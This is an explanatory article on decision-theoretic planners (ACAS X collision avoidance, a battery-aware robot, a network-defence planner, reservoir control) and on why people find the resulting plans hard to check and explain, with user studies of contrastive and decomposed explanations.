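The same simplified policy never issues an alert in the last five seconds, because its model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond and a later alert could not help. If the model allows for immediate responses, the policy does issue late alerts. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that a policy built on one fixed response can become less safe when real pilots respond differently. The model for ACAS X therefore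 assigns some probability to a wide range of delays.

### Nine rounds of tuning

Like most designers of reward functions, the developers set the costs largely by trial and error, but they tested each version much more thoroughly. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the developers computed a table, simulated it alongside TCAS, listed what was wrong and changed the costs. They wanted the new system to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

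The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which turned that weight into a strict prohibition.

Early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive ones that make pilots climb or descend. The developers raised the general penalty for alerts and added another that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The planner then replaced many climb and descend advisories with milder ones.

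| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversals | nearly five times as many | about two-thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | more | 28% fewer |

The ninth version did slightly worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advisories 6 percent more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should be safe and strengthens it only if necessary. TCAS tends to start with a strong advisory and then relax it. In the replayed encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to "level off" more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

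Changing the costs could not fix the extra alerts issued when two aircraft approach parallel runways, where they fly close together on purpose. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS in these encounters because its model did not include such approaches. In response, the developers added a separate table, ACAS Xo, which pilots can apply to one selected aircraft while the standard table, ACAS Xa, covers all other traffic.

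### How far the tests reach

Near-collisions are too rare to count in real traffic, so the developers used a model based on nine months of US radar recordings to simulate millions of encounters. The main measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for the ninth version of ACAS X.

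These totals include near-collisions that the systems cause, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of another that it would have missed. Their rate fell by half, from 1.62 to 0.81 percent, but they make up more than half of the risk that remains with ACAS X.

The developers counted alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around US airports. In their summary, Holland and colleagues report that ACAS X issued 59 percent fewer alerts than TCAS, but in their detailed results they give the reduction as 50 percent. Both comparisons favour ACAS X because TCAS had issued an alert in every recorded encounter, so they leave out any alerts ACAS X would add where TCAS gives none. Still, the reduction addresses a real problem, since more than 80 percent of recorded TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations. Half came from one situation, where pilots keep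 500 feet of vertical separation by sight.

The team also inspected hundreds of encounters by hand and flew some in a cockpit simulator. According to *ACAS X*, an overview from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, the family has now been tested in billions of hours of virtual flight.

Probabilistic verification computes the chance of a bad result over all the encounters that a model allows, whereas simulation only samples them. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied probabilistic verification to ACAS X, on tasks agreed with the development team. Existing tools were inadequate, so the researchers built their own, which used models written in an ordinary programming language.

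Other researchers used a theorem prover to work out which advisories are certain to keep an idealised pair of aircraft apart, then compared the results with an early version of the table. In some situations, the table's advisory was not one of the safe ones. This does not always mean the table is wrong, since in some encounters it is already too late for any advisory to guarantee safety. But each counterexample gives the developers a specific case to examine, which an average over millions of simulations does not.

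### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

Regulators now accept ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020, and the International Civil Aviation Organization added the system to its standards in 2022. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343*, which took effect on March 10, 2025, allows large aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, called this the first major change to Europe's rules on such equipment since 2015.

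It is less clear how many aircraft use ACAS X. Maggard reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a September 2023 presentation for the FAA, that no manufacturer had applied for approval under the 2020 standard. Bianco writes in a 2026 column, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, that the system has been in operation on commercial aircraft "for years", but he names no airline and gives no numbers. Since no manufacturer had applied by late 2023, it cannot have been many years.

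Pressure to adopt ACAS X increased after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. In 2026 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that now have to carry TCAS, and that airlines retrofit existing ones. It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give advisories at lower altitudes, where the system currently suppresses them.

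AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reports that investigators found ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react instead of about one. But the technical standard for ACAS Xr was still unpublished when the NTSB made its recommendations. The NTSB objected to the ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, partly because it would refer the question of requiring ACAS Xa to a committee instead of settling it. The *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* came in July 2026, a year and a half after the accident.

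Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that new FAA equipment standards, effective from February 2026, include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones.

On airliners, ACAS X issues advisories, which the FAA describes as recommended vertical manoeuvres, and the pilots fly the aircraft. Bianco explains that pilots may follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. According to Maggard, the FAA therefore treats a wrong or missing advisory as a "hazardous" failure and a false one as a less severe "major" failure. The planner also assigns a higher cost to a wrong or missing advisory than to a false one.

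### A robot that changes its own settings

Jamshidi, Cámara and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Meets Quantitative Planning*, built a planner that acts without asking a person. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, has to visit several places in a building on a limited battery. It can change its speed, turn sensors on or off, and switch between more and less accurate methods of working out where it is. Such settings can combine in over a million ways, each using a different amount of power.

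The state records the robot's location, heading, battery level and current settings. The actions are driving to a neighbouring location, changing the settings and recharging at a charging station. In the published example, the model checker PRISM finds the policy that reaches the goal in the least time. Energy needs no weight, because the battery level is part of the state and the robot stops if the battery runs too low.

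In the example, the robot uses 357 milliwatt-hours to cross one stretch of corridor at half speed and 628 at full speed. Suppose it has 1,500 left and must cross three such stretches. Crossing all three at full speed would use 1,884, and crossing two at full speed and one at half speed would use 1,613. The quickest feasible plan is to cross one at full speed and two at half speed, which uses 1,342. The 1,500 limit applies to every trip, not just to the average.

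The published model leaves out probabilities for clarity, but the robot still faces uncertainty in two ways. First, it does not know in advance how much power each combination of settings uses, so a learning program estimates this from a small number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the program's predictions were off by less than 10 percent, even for the most complicated power models. Second, the robot monitors its battery and progress, and replans if it meets an obstacle or has less energy than expected.

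Planning with every combination would take too long. With about 1,000 combinations, PRISM took about 10 seconds when the plan could change settings once and over 100 when it could change them twice. The system therefore gives PRISM only the combinations on the Pareto front of speed and power use. This loses nothing as long as the estimates are right and no other objective matters. With 10 to 180 combinations, planning stayed under 10 seconds even with three changes. The plan is a list of places to drive through and settings to use, which the robot carries out directly.

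MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the system independently and reported the results straight to DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work. All the tests ran in a simulator, with artificial power models. Each consisted of three runs of the same mission:

1. An undisturbed run with a simple rule that sends the robot to the nearest charging station when the battery is low.
2. A run with the same rule, in which the testers blocked a corridor or drained the battery.
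3. A run with the same kind of disturbance, in which the robot used the planner.

The testers ran more than 280 of these sets, of which 120 were valid. When they placed obstacles, the robot with the planner usually completed the whole mission. In about 18 percent of cases it completed more tasks than with the simple rule but did not finish the mission, and in about 9 percent it completed fewer tasks than with the rule. The battery tests produced few valid results, most of them successes.

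A set counted as valid only if the disturbance made the simple rule fail. This suits measuring how well a planner recovers from disturbances, but it leaves out every mission the simple rule could finish, so the tests cannot show how often the planner would do worse on those missions. The testers also placed the obstacles so that another route existed. Jamshidi and colleagues caution that the results apply only to robots, although they expect the approach to help with other configurable systems.

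### Defending a computer network

A project at Carnegie Mellon University, led by David Garlan and funded by the US National Security Agency, applies similar planning to defence against "advanced persistent threats", attacks in which skilled intruders stay inside a computer network for a long time. SoS-VO's *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, a description on a website for security researchers, sets out the project's aims. A defence plan can combine automatic steps with steps carried out by people, so the planner has to decide when to involve a person.

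An invented example shows how this becomes a planning problem. An alarm suggests that somebody has broken into a server. Disconnecting the server stops any attack but interrupts service for 60 minutes. An analyst can find out in 10 minutes whether the alarm is real, but in that time a real intruder would steal data that the organisation values as highly as 100 minutes of service. Disconnecting at once loses 60 minutes of service. If the alarm is real with probability p, asking the analyst first loses the equivalent of p × (100 + 60) minutes on average. Asking first is therefore better only if p is below 0.375.

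If the organisation values the data at 300 minutes instead, the boundary falls to about 0.17. The planner would then act automatically on an alarm with a 25 percent chance of being real instead of calling the analyst, so the weights also determine how much authority people keep. The project's planner makes its values explicit, partly so that users can correct them. The designers want users to be able to do this without knowing the underlying mathematics.

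SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10* reports that the team simulating attacks rewrote much of the program that generates possible attack paths, making it 100 to 500 times as fast. The program now traces how an attack would affect the data flowing through a network, as well as which machines it would reach. The team also tested its explanations of plans on people, but with a robot navigation task instead of a network under attack. The project reports no use on a working network.

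### Releasing water from a reservoir

For a reservoir, the state is the amount of water in the lake, usually together with the season, and the action is how much to release. The probabilities of different inflows can come from past records. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual way to combine the objectives into one reward: a large penalty for a flood, a smaller one for each period in which farmers get too little water, and a reward for the electricity produced.

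Suppose a lake can hold 4 units of water and now holds 3. This month, 1 unit will flow in with probability 0.8 and 3 units with probability 0.2. Farmers will need 4 units next month. The operator has to choose a release before knowing the inflow, and all released water passes through the turbines:

| Release now | Chance of a flood | Expected shortfall for farmers | Water through the turbines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
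| 0 units | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 unit | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 units | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |

If only floods and irrigation matter, releasing 1 unit is a bad choice, because it leaves the flood risk unchanged and takes water from the farmers. If electricity also matters, no other release dominates it. Leaving an objective out of the model can therefore remove options that some of the people affected would want to consider.

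A real planner has to look many months ahead, because the water left at the end of one month is the starting state for the next. It must also account for more interests. Hayes and colleagues add downstream flood protection, recreation and the environment. The finished plan is a rule that sets how much water to release for each lake level and season, or a set of such rules with different trade-offs.

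In reservoir management, the planner advises the human operator and representatives of the people affected. Hayes and colleagues cite research on reservoirs going back to 2006, but they don't describe any dam where a planner controls the gates by itself.

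## Why is a finished plan hard for a non-specialist to check?

Anyone can read the delivery robot's model. For example, one try at the direct route takes 2 minutes and succeeds four times in five, and going slow at the Junction takes 3 minutes. The finished plan is just as easy to read. If a collision counts as 15 minutes, the robot should go direct from Start and slow from the Junction. But the plan doesn't show that it is better than the other three plans, so the owner has to trust the planner or repeat the calculation.

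That takes a few lines of algebra for the robot, but nobody can do it by hand for a large problem. David Garlan and Bradley Schmerl, in a January 2019 progress report on SoS-VO, call it infeasible to understand an MDP plan by inspecting its policy and value function, because these lack the concepts that users care about. The value function lists the expected remaining cost from each state. For the robot, the values are 8.125 for Start and 3.75 for the Junction. Both numbers combine minutes and collisions, and the owner can't work out either quantity from them.

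### Too many rows

A policy written out as a table has one row for every state. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) describes a planner that recommends elective courses to university students. Each student makes only three decisions, one per term, but the model covers eleven courses with four possible grades each and has 117.4 million states. Reading the whole policy at one row per second, day and night, would take 3.7 years.

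Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) write in *dtControl 2+ε* that such tables are so large and unstructured that even experts in the field can't understand them. Engineers are reluctant to use a controller they don't understand because they can't properly maintain or certify it.

The table also doesn't show which rows matter. Suppose it has a row for the Yard behind the service door, where the robot never goes. A planner that uses linear programming can leave any action in that row, even driving in circles. This would be harmless in the Yard, but the same action at the Junction would prevent any parcel from arriving. To tell an odd row from a dangerous one, the reader needs to know how often the robot will be in that state. Kinská and colleagues note that many states in an MDP are so unlikely that a bad action there hardly affects the result, and they use this to shorten plans into small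 decision trees.

Plans that choose actions at random are even harder to check. The quickest policy with at most 0.25 expected collisions chooses randomly between going fast and going slow at the Junction. Someone who sees the robot go fast on Monday and slow on Tuesday can't tell whether it is following its plan or malfunctioning. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a random policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be difficult to explain to practitioners in fields such as healthcare.

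### The reasons lie in later steps

Even a single row is hard to judge. "Start: direct" looks sensible because one try costs 3.5 and the detour costs 5, but this is the wrong comparison. If the direct route worked only 60 percent of the time, one try would still cost 3.5, yet the detour would be the better choice. The planner compares the whole expected costs:

direct: 3.5 + 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 8.125 = 8.125

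detour: 5 + 3.75 = 8.75

The 3.75 and the first 8.125 stand for everything that may happen afterwards, and the table contains neither.

The best action in one place can also depend on conditions far away. If a shuttle takes the robot from the Yard to Goal in 3 minutes without collisions, the best action at Start is to take the service door, for a total of 5 minutes. If the shuttle takes 7 minutes instead, that total rises to 9 and the direct route is best again, even though nothing at Start has changed.

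Khan and colleagues give two reasons why people find a planner's choices hard to follow. People have little intuition for the probability of an event several steps ahead, and utility often expresses a preference among states rather than something tangible, such as money or time. The number of possible futures adds to the difficulty. If every action has four possible results, ten steps of a fixed plan can unfold in about a million ways.

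Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) point out in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* that with several objectives, the user has to follow all of these consequences for each objective and also notice how the objectives interact. A user could easily miss that the robot's detour-fast policy is dominated, because each of its two choices looks reasonable by itself.

### One score for different plans

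When a collision counts as 20 minutes, the four policies have only two different scores:

| Policy | Minutes | Collisions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| direct-slow | 5.5 | 0.175 | 9.0 |
| detour-slow | 8 | 0.05 | 9.0 |
| direct-fast | 3.5 | 0.325 | 10.0 |
| detour-fast | 6 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

An owner who sees only a score of 9.0 can't tell whether deliveries average 5.5 or 8 minutes. The two policies that score 10.0 differ even more, since direct-fast is the best plan for someone in a hurry and nobody who judges by these averages should want detour-fast.

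In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the owner of a household robot that broke a vase has the same problem. The owner can argue about a slightly higher risk of bumping into the dog, but not about a loss of 3.451 points.

Separate totals help only if the reader can interpret each one. Sukkerd and colleagues consider a robot that should avoid intruding on people. Intrusion has no standard unit, so the designer has to invent penalty points. If a shared office counts as one point and a private office as three, a total of three could mean three shared offices or one private one. Sukkerd and colleagues write that the expected sum of such points has no well-defined meaning.

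Plans with similar totals can also behave very differently. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, use a simulated submarine that has to find valuable treasure quickly. They placed treasures on both sides of the map, so neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can send the submarine in opposite directions. The direction would matter a great deal if one side were another country's territory, but a list of treasure values and travel times would not show it. According to *TREX* (2026), people typically choose among such policies from lists like this.

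Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy and look for pairs with similar totals but different behaviour. A person still has to decide whether the difference in behaviour matters, because that depends on facts the objectives leave out.

### Small changes in numbers the user never sees

Suppose the robot's owner raises the value of a collision from 19 minutes to 21. This crosses one of the two switching points, so the best plan changes from direct-slow to detour-slow. Deliveries now take 2.5 minutes longer on average and have less than a third as many collisions. The two plans' scores differ by only 0.125 minutes at either value, but the owner sees the robot suddenly take another route. Mone and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can have drastic effects in learning systems too.

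A probability can have the same effect. If a collision counts as 15 minutes, each try at the direct route counts as 3.5 minutes, so getting to the Junction that way counts as 3.5 / p minutes on average, where p is the chance that a try succeeds. The detour counts as 5 minutes. The robot should therefore take the detour if p is below 0.7, but someone watching it drive can't see p.

Watching the robot for a while won't reliably show whether the detour is better. If the true success rate were 65 percent, the detour would be better, but the robot would still succeed in at least 14 out of 20 tries about 42 percent of the time. In those cases, the owner would estimate the rate at 70 percent or more and see no reason to change the plan.

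A plan that looks right is also weak evidence that the numbers behind it are right. With the original probabilities, direct-slow is the best plan for any weight from 13.3 to 20. With a weight of 15, it is best for any success rate above 70 percent. A wrong number can therefore go unnoticed for months, then lead to a bad plan when something else changes.

### Misreading the numbers

Showing people the numbers helps only if they read them correctly. Direct-slow's 0.175 expected collisions per delivery is an average count, but it is easy to mistake for a 17.5 percent chance of a collision. If one delivery in 40 had seven collisions and the other 39 had none, the average would also be 0.175, but the chance of any collision in a delivery would be only 2.5 percent.

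Khan and colleagues give an example where the count is above 1. Their system explains the decisions of a program that reminds people with dementia how to wash their hands. A caregiver who asks why the program is staying silent is told that silence is likely to lead to "NoPrompt" "about 12.71 times". This figure is a discounted count rather than a probability. Each later step counts for 5 percent less than the one before, so even 100 steps without a prompt would add up to only about 20. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to explain the discounting to users.

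People misread genuine probabilities too. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. About two-thirds of the people in New York chose this answer, but in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time. A few people thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

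Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing *reference class*, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five out of ten patients would have a problem. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters.

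Misreading a probability doesn't always change a decision. The people who understood the rain forecast correctly would take an umbrella at an average chance of 56 percent, and those with the two wrong readings would take one at 54 and 51 percent. For the delivery robot, a misreading could make a large difference. "The direct route fails 20 percent of the time" could mean that one try in five fails, as in the model, or that something blocks the route on one day in five. After a failure, the robot should try again under the first reading but take the detour under the second.

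Averages are also hard to estimate. *What Do People Expect from Expected Value?* reports an experiment in which 136 people estimated averages. Their errors depended on how lopsided the possible results were, but not significantly on how widely the results were spread. Unexpectedly, instructions to calculate the average directly introduced another bias. The robot's delivery times are lopsided. Under direct-fast, 80 percent of deliveries take 3 minutes, but a few long ones raise the average to 3.5 minutes.

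A plan also involves many probabilities at once. In an experiment from *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people judged how likely an infection was when its total probability was 58 percent. Those who saw several probabilities judged it less likely than those who saw only the total. The effect appeared only among people who did not mention the total when they explained their answers. The robot's owner could make a similar mistake by focusing on each try's 80 percent success rate and overlooking that the robot is certain to arrive eventually.

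Better wording can prevent some of these errors. *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends statements of the form "X out of 100 people like you", which people consistently find easier to understand than percentages. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, accepts percentages if the reader knows what they are percentages of. By either standard, "about 175 collisions per thousand deliveries" is better than "0.175 expected collisions".

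The new wording may also change how serious the risk feels. *How numbers can trick your brain* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) reports that the same information can seem more or less risky depending on its presentation, and that larger numbers can feel riskier. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) draw on 1,119 findings from 316 papers about communicating probabilities, but their review is about health, where people usually face a few numbers rather than a plan with thousands.

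### Three questions about the same plan

Suppose the true success rate of the direct route is 80 percent and the owner considers a collision as bad as 15 minutes. The robot should go direct and then slow, but the owner sees it take the detour and then go slow. There are three possible faults, and each corresponds to a question the owner could ask:

- **Is the model right?** The model may give the direct route a success rate of 60 percent. The detour would then be the best choice if the model were correct.
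- **Are the weights mine?** The planner may count a collision as 25 minutes, which makes detour-slow the best plan for somebody else.
- **Is this the best plan for that model and those weights?** The numbers may be correct, but the program may have a bug or have stopped too early. It has then returned a plan with a cost of 8.75 when one with a cost of 8.125 was available.

All three faults produce the same two-line plan, so the owner can't tell them apart by reading it. Each fault also takes different knowledge to check. Checking the success rate takes records or someone who knows the building. Only the owner can judge the weight. A computer can check whether any other plan has a lower cost, because the two linear programmes for an MDP can together prove that none does. A person who tries to check the plan by thinking through the routes is therefore working on the question where human judgement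 is least useful.

The owner of the broken vase can raise the first two questions. Hayes and colleagues treat overestimating the risk to the dog as an error in the value estimate, and caring too much about a harmless bump as an error in the utility function. These errors have different remedies, and neither is visible in a single score.

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X shows that surprise is a poor guide to whether a plan has a fault, or which fault it has. In a simplified version of the system, experts were surprised by delayed alerts, which were a sensible choice. The system also gave no alerts in the last five seconds, because the model made a false assumption about how quickly pilots respond. Both behaviours were optimal for the model, and the table of advice didn't show which one came from a modelling error.

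Wrong weights may be especially hard to notice. In an experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, people were worse at judging a robot's plan when its weights differed from theirs, but no less confident.

### Is a readable model transparent enough?

People usually associate opaque AI with neural networks, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) names deep neural networks as a notable cause of the opacity of recent systems. A network that had learned to deliver parcels might contain a million numbers, none of which was the success rate of the direct route. An owner who thought the robot overestimated that rate would have no single number to correct.

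An engineer can change a number in an MDP from 0.8 to 0.6, run the planner again and see that the robot now takes the detour. Each number has a stated meaning, and if the model is small enough, the planner can compute the exact effect of such a change. The plan is still hard to check because it is large and the reasons for its choices depend on many possible futures. With a neural network, it is also hard to find out what the numbers represent.

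The contrast is less sharp in practice. The TurtleBot that planned around its battery level used a learning program's estimates of power consumption, and a planner can also take its probabilities from a neural network. Planners that use Monte Carlo tree search compute only the next action, so there may be no complete policy to inspect.

Some researchers regard a readable model as itself a form of explanation. In a survey of more than 250 papers, Saulières gives human-readable MDPs their own category because they let users understand what information an agent has, what it can do and how its environment works. This helps non-specialists check the model. For example, a caretaker who knows that a door often sticks can see that an 80 percent success rate for opening it is too high, without knowing anything about planning.

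Reading a model is not enough to predict the plan. When Booth, Knox and colleagues tested experts, about half wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted, although they had chosen every number in it themselves. Predicting the plan is much harder for a non-specialist given a model of thousands of numbers.

Kinská and colleagues argue that explaining the finished controller contributes significantly to validating the model. The five-second gap in the ACAS X alerts is an example of a mistake that is easier to see in the plan than in the model. An engineer who notices such a mistake can change the assumption behind it and run the planner again, but the owner of a delivery robot usually has only the route to judge the plan by.

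## Can the planner explain its choice, and does that help people judge it?

Along with a route, a planner can show the robot's owner the best plans it rejected, break down the score behind a single action, or identify the assumption on which the choice depends. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation on people, with mixed results.

### Showing the rejected plans

Sukkerd and colleagues use *contrastive explanation*, which explains why the planner chose its plan instead of specific alternatives that suit other priorities. To find these alternatives, their method requires an improvement on one objective at a time, then selects the plan that meets this requirement with the lowest weighted cost on the other objectives. The improved objective keeps a very small weight so that the selected plan is not worse on it than necessary. The method uses a mixed-integer program to exclude plans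 that choose actions at random, since these are harder to describe.

Suppose a collision counts as 15 minutes, so the delivery robot's plan is direct-slow. The program first demands an average of at most 4.5 minutes, which only direct-fast achieves. It then demands at most 0.1 collisions, which only detour-slow achieves. With the sentence pattern that Sukkerd and colleagues use, the explanation would be:

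> I could make deliveries 2 minutes shorter on average by going fast at the Junction instead, but this would add 0.15 expected collisions per delivery. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions. I could avoid 0.125 expected collisions per delivery by taking the detour instead, but this would make deliveries 2.5 minutes longer on average. I decided against it because the collisions avoided are not worth the extra time.

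The owner can judge both trades without knowing how the planner works. An owner who would accept 0.15 more collisions to save 2 minutes can tell that the planner is using the wrong weights. The text never mentions a weight, but the two refusals together imply that a collision counts as between 13.3 and 20 minutes.

The program must also set how large an improvement to require. If it requires very little, it may find a plan almost identical to the chosen one, from which the owner learns nothing. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a larger improvement but letting the program fall short of it at a penalty. If no plan is better on some objective, the program reports that the chosen plan already has the best possible value for that objective. For objectives without a natural unit, such as intruding on people, the program counts places by category, for example two places where the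 robot is "somewhat intrusive".

An owner can prefer the chosen plan to every alternative shown and still have the wrong plan. Suppose the robot can also cross the Junction at medium speed, so that direct-medium takes 4.5 minutes with 0.265 collisions. If the program requires only a small saving in time, it shows direct-medium and leaves out direct-fast. For an owner who counts a collision as 12 minutes, direct-slow totals 7.6 minutes, direct-medium 7.68 and detour-slow 8.6. This owner would approve direct-slow, although direct-fast totals 7.4.

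Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people recruited online, not counting seven excluded for invalid answers. Each person judged three plans for a robot crossing a building, and there were 48 questions in all. The researchers gave each participant a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Half of the plans were the best, and the planner had used different prices to make the other half. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half the participants also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives.

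The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. When the planner's prices differed from the participant's, the odds were only 0.36 times as high, with or without an explanation. These are odds ratios, and the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The article's statement that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct" is therefore misleading. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model gives these chances of a correct answer:

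| | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner used the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Planner used other prices | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, a typical participant approved 68 percent of the right plans and 56 percent of the wrong ones, and so could hardly tell the two apart. With explanations, a typical participant approved 89 percent of the right plans and 25 percent of the wrong ones. Confidence also rose by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

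This is strong evidence that the explanations help people apply a known set of priorities, but weaker evidence that they help people who have to work out their own. The researchers set the prices, so participants could add up the cost of each alternative with a calculator, and only people who had passed a test of this skill could take part. The robot's owner may not know how many minutes a collision is worth. The study also can't show whether the sentences helped, because no participant saw the alternatives without them.

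### Splitting the score of one action

Sometimes the owner only wants to know why the robot did one particular thing. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), split the expected score of each action into one part per objective. They then subtract the parts for one action from the parts for another. At Start, this gives:

| | Time | Collisions, at 15 minutes each | Total |
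| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| direct, then slow | 5.5 | 2.625 | 8.125 |
| detour, then slow | 8 | 0.75 | 8.75 |
| advantage of direct | 2.5 | −1.875 | 0.625 |

A program can draw the last row as a bar chart. With a dozen objectives there would be too many bars, so Juozapaitis and colleagues select the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose one route is better than another by 6 points on time, 4 on noise and 1 on battery use, but worse by 7 on collisions and 1 on floor wear. Time and noise add up to 10, which is more than the 8 points of disadvantages, so they are enough to justify the choice. The program then picks the fewest disadvantages that show why both advantages are needed. Collisions alone are enough, because 7 is more than the 6 points for time. The owner reads three reasons instead of five.

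The parts must describe what the robot will do. One learning method that Juozapaitis and colleagues examined estimates each part as if the program pursued only that objective. For the delivery robot, this gives the ideal point (3.5, 0.05), which no plan achieves. In a small grid world, a program trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. Waiting always had a higher estimated value, because the estimate included collecting some gold first and the treasure later. An exact planner avoids this error if it evaluates its finished policy on each objective.

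*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched a program play a simple strategy game and predicted, at 14 points, which object it would attack. After each prediction, one group saw bars for six kinds of reward. Another saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the program's estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw only the game. At the end, everyone described how the program made its decisions.

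Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. But the explanations did not reliably help people predict the next move. At three of the 14 points, the group with both predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants complained that there was too much to consider. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

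The bars helped a few people find a mistake. The program had learned its estimates while it still made occasional random moves, some of which hit its own side. Its estimates therefore included large penalties for hitting friendly units, even though it no longer made random moves. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. A single total would have hidden the mistake, but most people who saw the bars still missed it.

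### Giving just enough reasons

Khan and colleagues had already used the name *minimal sufficient explanation* in 2009, for a somewhat different method. They write a policy's value as a sum with one term for each kind of reward, namely the size of the reward multiplied by the expected number of times the policy collects it. Their program keeps the fewest terms that prove the recommended action is the best one. For every term it leaves out, it assumes the lowest possible reward:

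V\* ≥ Σ λᵢ rᵢ (terms kept) + Σ λᵢ r_min (terms left out) > Q(s, a) for every other action a.

Here λᵢ is the expected count, rᵢ is the reward, V\* is the value of the recommended action and Q(s, a) is the value of another action. For example, a student might get 100 points for completing six courses, 50 for covering three subject areas, and nothing otherwise. The recommended courses give an 86 percent chance of the first and a 90 percent chance of the second, so their value is 86 + 45 = 131. If the next-best choice is worth 80, the first term is enough, because 86 exceeds 80. If the next-best choice is worth 125, the explanation needs both terms. Close decisions therefore tend to need longer explanations.

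In 182 situations from the course adviser's model, 134 explanations needed one term and 48 needed two. Explanations for the handwashing program needed between two and six of 19 possible terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that this method gives longer explanations than their own method does, because it assumes the worst about every term it leaves out.

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five recommendations each, three explained by the program and two by human advisers. Students understood the program's explanation without further information in 59 percent of cases, believed it was accurate in 76 percent and found it helpful for their decision in 71 percent. When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57 percent chose both kinds together, 32 percent the advisers' alone and 11 percent the program's alone.

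These figures measure what the students thought of the explanations. In 26 cases a student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in nine of these the explanation changed the student's mind. We can't tell whether those nine changes were improvements. In most of the other cases, the student cared about something that the model left out, such as career plans. No explanation based on the model could have settled that disagreement, and a student with the same concern who accepted the recommendation anyway might have ended up with worse courses.

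### "Why not the detour?"

The students often asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, and Khan and colleagues extended their program to answer this. Such questions seem to be typical. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. About 90 percent of these were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a certain action at all.

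Krarup and colleagues turn a question from the owner into a constraint. If the owner asks "why not the detour?", the program forbids the direct route, plans again and compares the new plan, detour-slow, with the old one. The owner can then accept the answer, ask something else, or add a second constraint. This method lets the owner choose the comparison, unlike that of Sukkerd and colleagues.

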